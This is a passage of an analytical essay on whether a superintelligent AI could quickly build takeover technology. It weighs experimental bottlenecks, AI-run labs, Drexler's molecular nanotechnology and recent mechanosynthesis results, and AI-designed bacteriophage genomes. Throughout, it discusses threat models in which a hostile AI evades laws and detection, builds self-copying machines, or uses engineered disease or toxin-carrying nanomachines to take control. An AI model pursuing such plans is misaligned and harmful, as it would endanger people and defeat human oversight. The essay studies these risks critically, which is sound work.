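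In the earlier example, twenty perfectly chosen experiments could pick the right answer out of a million candidates only if somebody had thought to include it. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) describes a controlled system with three variables, in which an AI that preferred simple models and ran experiments only where its models disagreed could spend its effort on small differences between models that all left out the same effect. The paper recommends spreading the early experiments across ranges that nobody has measured, then concentrating on anything odd. An AI could run all the early experiments in parallel, so this need not take much longer, but each unexpected result would require at least one more round.

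### Einstein's data and the genome's machines

General relativity is Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of thought making an experiment unnecessary. They say that eight years passed before the theory was tested on new data, from the 1919 eclipse, and that this did not slow science because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

The wait was about three and a half years, since Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915. It was eight years only if counted from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction of how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight. That prediction was half the correct value. He corrected it by developing the theory further, before any astronomer had measured the bending, so the actual history supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument better than their version does.

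Einstein could check general relativity against Mercury's orbit only because astronomers had been timing the planet's movements for generations. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier noticed a discrepancy in its orbit in 1859, using more than a century of observations, and explained it with an undiscovered planet. This was a sensible guess, because the same kind of reasoning had led him to Neptune in 1846. Other astronomers spent decades looking for the new planet, which doesn't exist. A superintelligence in 1859 might have thought of general relativity immediately, but it would still have wanted a way to rule out an undiscovered planet.

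General relativity is also an unusually favourable case because a few equations cover the whole universe. Most of biology and engineering consists of particular facts. Even someone with perfect knowledge of physics couldn't deduce which proteins a bacterium happens to make.

The Human Genome Project is the supplement's example of people removing bottlenecks as they went along. The plan allowed fifteen years and $3 billion. With better methods and equipment, the project mapped most of the genome in its last two years, and it finished two years early and $300 million under budget.

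The Human Genome Project took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen, which is only about 1.15 times faster. If researchers did over half the work in the last two years, the whole job would have taken less than four years at that pace. But they could not have started at that pace, because the machines did not exist in 1990. Even the later machines could not read about 8% of the genome, mostly repeated sequences, and another group filled in most of those gaps only in 2022. A laboratory can now sequence a person's genome in under a day. Better instruments can therefore make a job thousands of times faster, but here that took several generations of instruments over three decades. An AI could design each generation sooner, but it would still have to build one and get it working before using it to learn what the next one needed.

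### A century of biology in a decade

The best-known attempt to estimate the overall effect is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

The essay names five things that would limit even these geniuses. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which was also Kelly's example. Some systems are so chaotic that even an enormous increase in computing power would extend predictions only slightly further ahead. People impose limits through laws, habits and the need for consent. And some things are physically impossible.

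An AI could eventually get around some of these limits, for example by inventing a test on cells to replace one on live animals. Amodei therefore expects the limits to matter most at first. A hostile AI could also ignore most of the limits that people impose, though it would still have to wait as long as anyone else for cells to grow. It wouldn't need regulators to approve a weapon, for example, but breaking the law might draw attention to it.

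Amodei guesses that AI would speed up the most important discoveries in biology at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

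The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because some of those 25 years were spent collecting data. In the 1980s, biologists found a strange repeated pattern in bacterial DNA. They did not show that it was part of an immune system until 2007, when they exposed yoghurt bacteria to viruses and the bacteria became resistant. A genius in 1990 would have had little evidence to work from. Getting from the 2007 experiment to gene editing took only about five years, though a genius might well have shortened that.

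Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both would mean going at least a hundred times faster. He thinks experiments and new equipment need an "irreducible" number of attempts, each with its own delay, but a great many projects could go through those attempts at the same time. If every major discovery needed three years of sequential experiments, a year of work would produce none, but five years might produce thousands. For a sudden takeover, the three-year delay matters more than the number of discoveries, because an attacker may need only one discovery.

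*Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Amodei doesn't expect AI to become qualitatively far smarter than people. If so, his estimate is for a less capable AI than the one in Yudkowsky's scenario, and it doesn't set a maximum for that AI. A commenter under *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of Amodei's essay, didn't see how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks in the essay were unavoidable. That is a fair objection to calling a delay irreducible, but it gives no reason to think that finding a way round would take days rather than years.

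Amodei has changed his forecasts for physical technology surprisingly little as AI has improved. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he expected robotics to be transformed perhaps "another year or two" after the geniuses arrived, and the economy to grow by 10% to 20% a year. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further on simulation, suggesting that AI might soon replace many slow steps in drug testing, such as some animal toxicity studies. Drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulation. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he thought AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. But the same essay repeats a familiar forecast for medicine, that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

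Asimov Press doubts some of this, arguing that Amodei has confused a drug's chance of success with the time a trial takes. It also argues that AI can't design much better drugs until it has learned from more data on people, especially from small early trials. If so, some of the slow experiments would have to come before the simulations meant to replace them.

### Proofs and proteins

Mathematics shows what AI can do when it doesn't have to wait for experiments. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002. The conjecture implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement or schedule, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used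 a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line.

It is therefore hard to argue that AI only recombines familiar ideas. But Hall (2026) points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that nothing similar has happened in drug discovery or experimental biology. AI companies sell much the same models to mathematicians and biologists, so a lack of general intelligence can't be the whole explanation. Unlike a proof, a new protein needs testing in a living system. This difference also makes it easier to train models on proofs, because they can attempt millions and learn immediately which ones worked.

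Proteins are an intermediate case, and the best evidence that AI can sometimes replace laboratory work. A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, which can take months or years to find by experiment. *Introductory Notes* (2026), an essay in the journal *Dædalus*, reports that Google DeepMind has released AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins. That is more than a thousand predictions for each structure measured by experiment. But AlphaFold 2 relied on a database of about 170,000 measured structures, which biologists had built up over half a century, starting in the 1950s.

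Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that this is typical. The clearest breakthroughs have come in fields that already had good datasets, not in those with the most sophisticated mathematical or physical models.

Whether a newly designed protein will work is harder to judge by computer, so researchers make the designs and test them. In 2023, Watson and colleagues used RFdiffusion, a design program from David Baker's laboratory, to design proteins that would each stick to one of five targets. About 19% of the designs did. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, announced in 2024, had success rates between 9% and 88% on seven targets and produced no working designs for an eighth.

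With a 19% success rate, a laboratory could test twenty designs in one round and probably find one that works. If the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.81^20, or over 98%. Even a machine with 100 new parts might be feasible. Testing fifty designs for each part would take 5,000 tests, again in a single round, and give about a 99.7% chance of finding at least one working version of every part. This is a good answer to the worry that errors accumulate when everything has to work the first time, because the AI could test the parts separately before assembling them.

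The calculation favors the AI, though. AlphaProteo's eighth target shows that failures are not independent, since a program that models a problem badly can fail at it fifty times. Sticking to a target is also much simpler than moving, copying or assembling something. And parts that work separately may not work together, so the AI would need at least one more round to test them in combination. Still, two or three rounds would take far less time than the decades in *Contra EY*.

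### AI in charge of the laboratory

Several groups have now let AI choose experiments as well as interpret them. In late 2026, Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one combined the model Gemini 4 Argon with a system that runs a robotic chemistry laboratory, and let the AI choose a promising research direction. According to Inc. Russia, developing and testing a new way to join carbon atoms by removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule, all in a single vessel, took 31 days.

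The AI planned 384 experiments in half an hour. Most did not produce the desired result. Human chemists noticed that some of the starting materials were incompatible and helped the AI adjust the conditions. The project ended with 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. The method uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative.

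A month is very fast for a new chemical method. But the half hour of planning was less than 0.1% of the 31 days, so an AI that planned the same series instantly would have saved almost no time. An AI that spotted the incompatible materials beforehand would have saved more, and a superintelligence might have done so, since the human chemists could recognise the problem. The project therefore gives some support to both sides, because better thinking would have prevented some of the failures, but somebody would still have had to run the reactions.

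A laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has a similar system for studying yeast. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, the researchers gave it about 60,000 known relationships in yeast biology, and it used these and new measurements to generate 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The researchers chose hypotheses about five of the amino acids to test. The AI designed the experiments, and robots did most of the liquid handling, growth and sampling, though people did some of the physical work. The experiments showed a few little-studied effects, including that one substance partly protects yeast from formic acid. These findings about one of the best-understood organisms are useful, but they are nowhere near a new technology.

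The record in materials science is more disputed. In 2023, the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. A group that included the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop then re-examined the measurements and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In many cases the software had probably mistaken a known compound for a new one. If the group is right, speed in the laboratory doesn't help much unless the AI can identify what it has made.

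A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a student at MIT, reported that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. People still cite the 44% figure in arguments about AI and science, but it isn't reliable.

### Ten years of work in two days

The most quoted example of thought replacing experiments is Google's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ за дві доби знайшов відповідь, яку вчені шукали 10 років* reports that biologists asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They had already found the answer after about ten years of research but had not yet published it. They had found that the pieces make their own protein shells and use tails from viruses that infect bacteria. The system produced five hypotheses within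 48 hours and ranked the right one first.

The comparison between ten years and two days is misleading because the ten years included discovering an important part of the answer that was public by the time the AI was asked. In 2023 some of the same biologists had published a paper reporting that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The AI did not have the final answer, but its four other hypotheses still needed testing, and without the biologists' experiments the right one would have been an untested guess. It was still an excellent guess, and it might have saved the biologists a good deal of time if they had received it at the start of the last stage of their work.

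A second, less flattering case comes from Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which retells a *Nature* report about Anna Pertl, a doctoral student who asked Co-Scientist how to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Overnight, the system read more than 700 papers, came up with 108 strategies and rejected 107. The remaining strategy was to glue together the clusters of protein that activate the gene, the opposite of what others in the field were trying to do. Pertl and a colleague had first spent almost an hour correcting the system, which had mistaken the clusters for the drug when they were the target. When Pertl repeated the request some weeks later and added the time and money available for a doctorate, the system found no viable idea.

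Better AI should remove the need for the hour of correction, but it may not remove the shortage of time and money. An AI could look for cheaper experiments, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Co-Scientist looked for them in this case and found none, though a superintelligence might have found some.

### More ideas than anyone can test

If experiments are becoming the bottleneck, scientists who use AI should be noticing it. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Over the previous two years, 44% said, their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as collecting data or doing physical experiments.

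Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted unusually keen users of AI. The scientists also gave impressions of their backlogs rather than counts. A quarter reported a smaller backlog, so AI must be helping some people to test ideas or discard them. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study did not measure the quality of the hypotheses. If most are poor, a smarter AI could shorten the backlog by discarding them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) predicts that this kind of selection will become a large part of research, because even simulations require money and computing time.

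How scientists use AI today is also weak evidence of what it could do in charge of a laboratory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's requests. Doing those tasks faster would not speed up the experiments themselves.

The survey is still consistent with the arithmetic. In the ten-year project with eight years of thinking, an AI that made thinking only four times faster would cut the total to four years, and experiments would go from a fifth of the time to half. Further improvements in thinking could then at most halve the remaining time. Any reduction beyond that would require faster experiments, and laboratory automation is still patchy. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that it mostly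 covers some kinds of chemistry, that animal experiments are much harder to automate, and that existing robotic laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

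## Whether molecular nanotechnology can be built, and how soon

The central invention in the one-week scenario is a molecular factory that can copy itself. In the 1992 book *Nanosystems*, Eric Drexler worked out how such a factory might operate. The debate about it was mostly theoretical for three decades, but since late 2025 a Canadian company has reported experiments directly relevant to it.

### Drexler's design

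Ordinary chemistry mixes molecules and relies on random collisions. Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which a tiny arm holds a reactive molecule at its tip and presses it against the exact spot where the new bond should form. In the nanotechnology supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare ordinary chemistry to shaking bags of Lego bricks and mechanosynthesis to placing each brick by hand.

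The arm must be stiff, because heat makes everything jiggle. The typical size of the wobble is:

wobble = √(kT / stiffness)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond, so it would nearly always hit the right atom. An arm a hundred times softer would wobble by 0.2 nanometres and often miss. Drexler therefore chose diamond and similarly rigid materials, which nanotechnologists call "diamondoid". Cooling also reduces the wobble, which is nearly nine times smaller at 4 kelvin than at room temperature.

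Drexler's book includes designs for gears, arms and computers. One gear has about 3,500 atoms, fewer than a molecule of haemoglobin. The arms could make the parts for more arms, so a complete factory could build another. This matters more than the speed of any one arm. A single arm placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to make a gram of diamond. But Drexler calculated that tiny factories could double their number every hour. At that rate, one factory weighing a trillionth of a gram would multiply into a gram of factories after 40 hours and a tonne after 60.

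He deliberately analysed crude designs. His computers used sliding diamond rods because in 1992 these were easier to analyse than electronics. His sketch of one arm needed millions of atoms, but a later version needed only 2,596. The performance figures may therefore be too low.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines were impossible. He said that a reaction involves several neighbouring atoms as well as the one being added, and that there isn't room for enough "fingers" to control them all. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers.

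Drexler answered in a 2003 open letter, published by the Foresight Institute, that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without such fingers, and that his machines would not need them either. An arm would position a molecule already bonded to its cargo, and ordinary chemical forces would then carry out the reaction.

Later that year the chemistry magazine C&EN printed an exchange between Drexler and Smalley. Smalley now argued that enzymes need water, which would severely limit what an enzyme-like machine could make. In a 2004 letter, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions, but none who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis requires water. Smalley's claim was weak, since chemists routinely make molecules in other solvents and chip makers deposit silicon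 from gases.

Both men accepted that ribosomes assemble molecules in a controlled order. They disagreed about whether dry, rigid machines could do something similar, and neither had an experiment that could settle the question.

In 2006 the US National Academies reached a more careful conclusion in a review ordered by Congress. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* quotes the main passages. The committee thought that molecules could assemble themselves into simple materials and devices, but probably not into complex products, because the chance of an error grows with the number of parts. For more controlled methods, theorists had calculated efficiencies, but the committee found no experiments that would support reliable predictions of speed, error rates or feasibility, and it recommended doing some. It neither endorsed Drexler's view nor found that he was wrong.

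### The search for diamondoid bacteria

In 2023 the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal investigated how close anyone had come to building the "diamondoid bacteria" in Yudkowsky's scenario. Google Scholar had no matches for the phrase. The closest real research was by the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started informally in 2000. Its members hoped to have mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly and large-scale parallel assembly by 2023, and commercial nanofactories by 2030.

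As far as titotal could tell, all the publications on the group's list were theoretical. In one typical paper, the researchers simulated a tool that carried a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface. The pair readily bonded to the surface, but it tended to come away with the tool when the tool pulled back, which was a specific form of Smalley's sticky-fingers problem. A tool containing germanium failed in four out of five simulated attempts, and a silicon version failed every time. Calculations in a later paper indicated that the germanium tool would work reliably, which titotal found hard to believe. The simulations also showed that two loaded tools would fuse if they met.

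Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham was the only experimental team to join the collaboration, and it abandoned diamond after ten months. Only one group had ever imaged the relevant diamond surface atom by atom, and without an image nobody can tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. Moriarty's team switched to silicon and used a microscope tip to flip pairs of atoms between two positions.

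Other groups had moved single atoms, though not to build machines. In 1990 IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with xenon atoms at 4 kelvin, but the atoms rested on the surface without bonding strongly to it. In 2003 a team in Japan pulled chosen silicon atoms out of a surface by mechanical force alone, at about 78 kelvin. Some of the same researchers later worked at room temperature, swapping atoms between a tip and a surface to write "Si". The letters contained 12 atoms and took about an hour and a half. At that rate, placing 100,000 atoms, fewer than a ribosome contains, would take about 17 months.

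None of this work had produced a rigid moving part, let alone a machine that could make one. titotal guessed that a nanofactory, if it was possible at all, was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research. titotal also called research on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead", but wrote that better imaging of the atoms might revive it.

### Carbon atoms on silicon

Two years later, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) described a better way of imaging, though for silicon rather than diamond. Researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, developed the method. Freitas and Merkle are among the paper's authors.

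A scanning tunnelling microscope usually moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. Researchers often don't know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, so the tip is a poor chemical tool. At CBN the moving probe has a flat silicon end, and tall molecules stand on the surface beneath it. Each molecule acts as an upward-pointing tip that produces an image of the probe. Chemists designed the molecules, so they know what is at the end of each one. In 27 of 28 trials, one of these molecules also pulled a chosen hydrogen atom off the probe.

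Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, then used the method to add atoms. They worked at 4 kelvin in these steps:

1. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon with pulses of voltage, which left two reactive sites.
2. They raised the voltage to remove an iodine atom from the end of a tool molecule, exposing a pair of carbon atoms.
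3. They lined up the tool with the reactive sites, set the voltage to zero and pushed the surfaces together. If nothing happened, they pushed 0.05 nanometres further the next time, and they took an image after each attempt.
4. Once a bond had formed, they pulled the surfaces apart, leaving the carbon pair on the silicon.
5. They moved to a fresh tool molecule to inspect the result and make the next addition.

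Cowie and colleagues placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X. They also added a second pair to one already on the surface, which made a chain of four carbon atoms. In a four-step sequence that produced two such chains side by side, the success rates were 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%. Multiplying these gives about a 70% chance of completing all four steps without a mistake.

That is remarkable chemistry, but it is a long way from manufacturing. Drexler's 3,500-atom gear would take 1,750 steps if each step added two atoms. With a success rate of 97% per step, the chance of a perfect gear would be effectively zero. Even with a rate of 99.9%, the chance would be only about 17%. A factory would need much more reliable reactions or a way to find and repair mistakes.

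There has been some progress on both. On bare silicon, the original tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs. The new version removed a silicon atom every time, in 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and 100 at 77 kelvin. The true failure rate could still be nearly 2%, but the result shows that a small change to the tool can make a large difference. In one case a stray silicon atom remained on the surface, and the researchers removed it with another tool.

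Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, written by advocates of cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them), presents these results as substantial support for Drexler against Smalley. That seems right on the narrow question of sticky fingers, because a tool can hold carbon, put it in a chosen place and let go. The failed simulations had shown that Smalley's objection was a real design problem, but it wasn't a fundamental physical limit.

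Biostasis also acknowledges that this isn't a molecular assembler. The tools change when they react, and researchers can't yet reload them. Researchers also carry out the operations one at a time. All the evidence comes from a company that hopes to sell the technology and keeps much of its data private, so it would be useful for another laboratory to repeat the work.

### Why nobody can simply calculate the answer

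An AI could avoid many experiments if it could predict every reaction from the laws of physics, but the computation needed to solve the equations exactly becomes impractically large as atoms are added.

The difficulty is that electrons repel each other, so a computer can't calculate each one's behavior separately. Suppose each electron could be in any of ten places. Two electrons would have 100 possible arrangements, and ten would have 10 billion. Fourteen carbon atoms have 84 electrons, and even 80 electrons would have 10^80 arrangements, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe.

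Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, uses the overall density of the electrons instead of tracking every arrangement. More accurate methods keep more detail about how electrons avoid each other, but the computation they need grows faster with the size of the system.

| Size of the system | Cost if it grows with the cube of size (typical of density functional theory) | Cost if it grows with the seventh power (typical of a very accurate method) |
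|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Twice as large | 8 | 128 |
| Ten times as large | 1,000 | 10 million |

The methods that take less computing power can get small energy differences wrong, and those differences sometimes determine which of two reactions happens. Simple versions of these methods also miss the weak attraction between nearby surfaces, known as the van der Waals force, though chemists can add a correction for it.

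CBN's carbon pairs are an example. When a tool pulls away, either its bond to the carbon or the new bond between the carbon and the silicon breaks. Using small molecules as stand-ins, Cowie and colleagues calculated a strength of 5.200 electronvolts for the tool's bond and 5.139 for the silicon bond. On those figures alone, the silicon bond should break first, leaving the carbon on the tool. In the experiments, the carbon nearly always stayed on the silicon. A fuller simulation of the movement agreed with the experiments, so theory was useful here. But the two bond strengths differ by only about 1%, and chemists consider a calculation very accurate if its error is about two-thirds of that gap.

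A commenter who founded and runs a molecular nanotechnology company thought years of laboratory work were unavoidable, for people or AI. Simulations of diamond-building reactions had given precise predictions that failed in the laboratory, and the founder saw no way for an AI to know which approximations to trust unless it had measurements. Another commenter disagreed, giving a 40% chance that 10,000 brilliant engineers could design the technology with a billion years to think, limited computing power and essentially no useful experiments. The founder compared this to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, which no amount of thinking will reveal.

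The comparison is too pessimistic, because chemistry has known laws and existing data, while a stranger's choice of fingers has neither. An AI might also choose reactions with such large energy differences that small errors wouldn't matter. But a 40% chance that a billion years of thought would be enough is weak support for a one-week timetable, even if each copy of the AI thinks a million times faster than a person.

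Some parts of the design are easier than others. A rigid, slowly turning gear won't make or break bonds as it moves, so models that need much less computation can describe it. The founder expected AI to help greatly with such parts. Experiments would be hardest to avoid for the chemistry at the end of the arm, which is needed to make the gear.

### If diamond fails

Yudkowsky says that if one design fails, an AI could try another. The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose there were ten independent routes to a self-copying machine, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one worked would be 89%, and ruling out one route would lower it only to 87%. But if all ten needed the same unproven chemistry, the failure of one could be evidence that the others would fail too. Defenders presumably choose some of the most promising routes as examples, so a failure should reduce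 their confidence at least a little.

The main alternative, used in Yudkowsky's mail-order route, is to start with proteins and use them to build stiffer tools. titotal doubted that this would help with the difficult chemistry, because a wobbly protein seems worse at holding a reactive tool than a computer-controlled microscope is. This is a reasonable objection to building diamond with proteins, but an early machine might not need diamond.

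Drexler had also considered less direct routes. In *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, a talk for a US Department of Energy workshop, Drexler (2015) proposed using positioning devices with a growing range of chemistries and components. Building a structure from larger blocks takes fewer steps than building it atom by atom. He also expected programmable positioning to speed up experimental cycles, which would help an AI because it can't do the experiments just by thinking.

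Researchers have already made some moving parts from biological materials. In 2022 David Baker's laboratory designed protein axles and rings that assembled themselves into simple rotors, though nothing drove their rotation. The same year, a team in Munich built a motor from folded DNA that turned in one direction in an alternating electric field. In 2025 Baker's laboratory reported enzymes, designed from scratch, that could carry out a multi-step reaction. These are better machine parts than anyone has made from diamond, but none can build a copy of itself.

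### Is biology weak?

Yudkowsky and titotal also disagreed about how much stronger artificial machines would be than living ones. Yudkowsky had said that proteins are held together by "static cling", meaning the weak forces between different parts of a folded chain. titotal objected that this was false as a description of the whole protein, because the chain itself has covalent bonds, the same general kind that hold diamond together. A heated protein may lose its shape and then fold up again as it cools, because the chain remains intact. Enzymes also need to flex to work, so stiffness isn't always an advantage.

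Yudkowsky replied that the weak points matter most when one machine attacks another. Weak forces hold a cell membrane together, and a machine with a diamond shell could tear it open. The supplement does mention the strong bonds along the protein chain, mainly in its notes.

titotal's description of proteins is more accurate, but a lump of diamond is much harder to pull apart than a folded protein. The dispute isn't very important to the takeover argument, because a weapon doesn't have to be made of strong material. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine tiny machines killing people with botulinum toxin, which is itself a protein and can kill someone with a dose of a millionth of a gram. Strength would matter more if the AI wanted its machines to replace factories and power stations.

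### Slow science or a small budget?

The field may have made so little progress in thirty years more because of low funding than because of technical difficulty. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued its members' time and equipment at about $200,000 a year from 2001 to 2007 and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010, or $3.8 million over ten years. The Human Genome Project cost about 700 times as much. CBN's progress with funding from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company supports the idea that money was part of the problem.

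However, scientists and investors had reasons to stay away from the field. Open Philanthropy found little consensus about whether atomically precise manufacturing was feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes the field as being at an early stage, with older, speculative papers dominating much of the literature. An AI could pay for more laboratories, but these would be hard to hide.

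Large investments in companies with suggestive names aren't necessarily evidence of progress either. A commenter on titotal's essay listed Atomic Machines as a possible nanotechnology venture. The company emerged from secrecy in October 2026 with $250 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a fast relay*. Its first product is a power switch for data centres, 9.5 millimetres across. The smallest features it can make are a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, or thousands of atoms, which is too large to count as molecular nanotechnology.

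### An illustrative timetable

The Nanofactory Collaboration lists four abilities that a diamond factory would require: mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly, assembly on a massive scale and mechanical design. The table divides the work into smaller stages, starting from what researchers could do in late 2026.

| Stage | State in late 2026 | Needs physical trials? |
|---|---|---|
| Design the parts and the factory layout | Some designs and software exist | Mostly not, once researchers have measured the reactions |
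| Add and remove enough kinds of atoms to make a solid part | Carbon pairs added to silicon; hydrogen and silicon atoms removed | Yes |
| Reload tools and repair mistakes automatically | Tools change after use; researchers have corrected a simple error | Yes |
| Make a stiff part that moves | Computer models | Yes |
| Assemble parts into an arm that can do the chemistry | Computer models | Yes |
| Run huge numbers of arms with power, cooling and raw materials | Outline designs | Yes |
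| Make the whole factory build a working copy | Calculations | Yes |

Six of these stages need trials. Suppose each requires the same number of rounds of making and testing, one after another. If thinking takes no time, then:

total time = 6 × rounds per stage × length of a round

| Rounds per stage | One day per round | One week per round | One month per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 month | 7 months | 2.5 years |
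| 20 | 4 months | 2.3 years | 10 years |
| 100 | 20 months | 11.5 years | 50 years |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how many rounds each stage would take, and some stages might overlap or prove impossible. The table mainly shows what a given timetable assumes. To finish 30 rounds in a week, an AI would have to complete each one in under six hours. With 120 rounds, it would have 84 minutes for each, including the time to make any new molecules or equipment.

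The length of a round would vary widely. Repeating a known reaction in a new place might take less than a day. A new tool molecule would take longer because chemists would have to make and test it, and a new kind of microscope would take longer still. Automation should shorten some of this work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. The first working molecular arms might also make later rounds much faster, as Yudkowsky expects. But even if the last two stages took no time, the total would fall by only a third, because the first four would still depend on ordinary laboratories.

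titotal doubted that even a million superintelligences could do all this in a year with the resources on Earth, since building enough laboratories might take longer than that. Another commenter suggested spreading the uncertainty over many possible amounts of research. In their example, each tenfold increase beyond what people have done gets 5% of the remaining probability. On that rule, a millionfold increase would give about a 26% chance of success. However, a million times as much thinking isn't a million times as much research if the number of microscopes stays the same.

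A factory that passed every stage might still work only in a cold vacuum chamber supplied with purified molecules. Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria would have to do the same chemistry in warm, damp air. That would add at least one more stage, probably a hard one, because the exposed carbon on CBN's tools would react with almost anything that touched it.

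## What biotechnology makes possible, and how fast defences could follow

Takeover stories that don't use molecular nanotechnology usually use biology instead. Bacteria already gather raw materials, repair themselves and multiply, and viruses multiply inside the cells they infect. Starting from a living thing therefore skips most of the stages between CBN's carbon chains and a self-copying factory. Both AI 2027 and the story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* include an engineered disease.

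Stories like these claim both that an AI could help cause a very deadly pandemic and that the pandemic would put the AI in control of the world or end humanity. Evidence for the first claim isn't necessarily evidence for the second, because a disease could kill a tenth of the world's population and still leave people in charge of governments, armies and the power supply to every data centre.

### Viruses designed by AI

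In September 2025, a team led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported the first complete genomes written by AI, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. The genomes were for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The journal *Science* published the study in August 2026.

The team used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, that had learned patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The researchers started from a natural virus with only 11 genes. According to Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025), scientists first read this virus's whole genome in 1977, first built it from chemicals in 2003, and used it as the template for the AI's designs in 2025.

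The models generated thousands of candidates, and the researchers chose nearly 300 to test. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), they assembled 285, of which 16 produced working viruses. Some of the 16 killed bacteria better than the natural virus did, and a mixture of them worked against bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

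A success rate of 16 in 285, or about 6%, is enough if a laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a good designer needs few rounds of experiments. But the AI was varying an existing virus, and researchers can quickly test whether a design works in a dish of bacteria. They also left viruses that infect complex organisms out of the relevant training data. IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature* notes that the results don't show that AI can create a disease that affects people.

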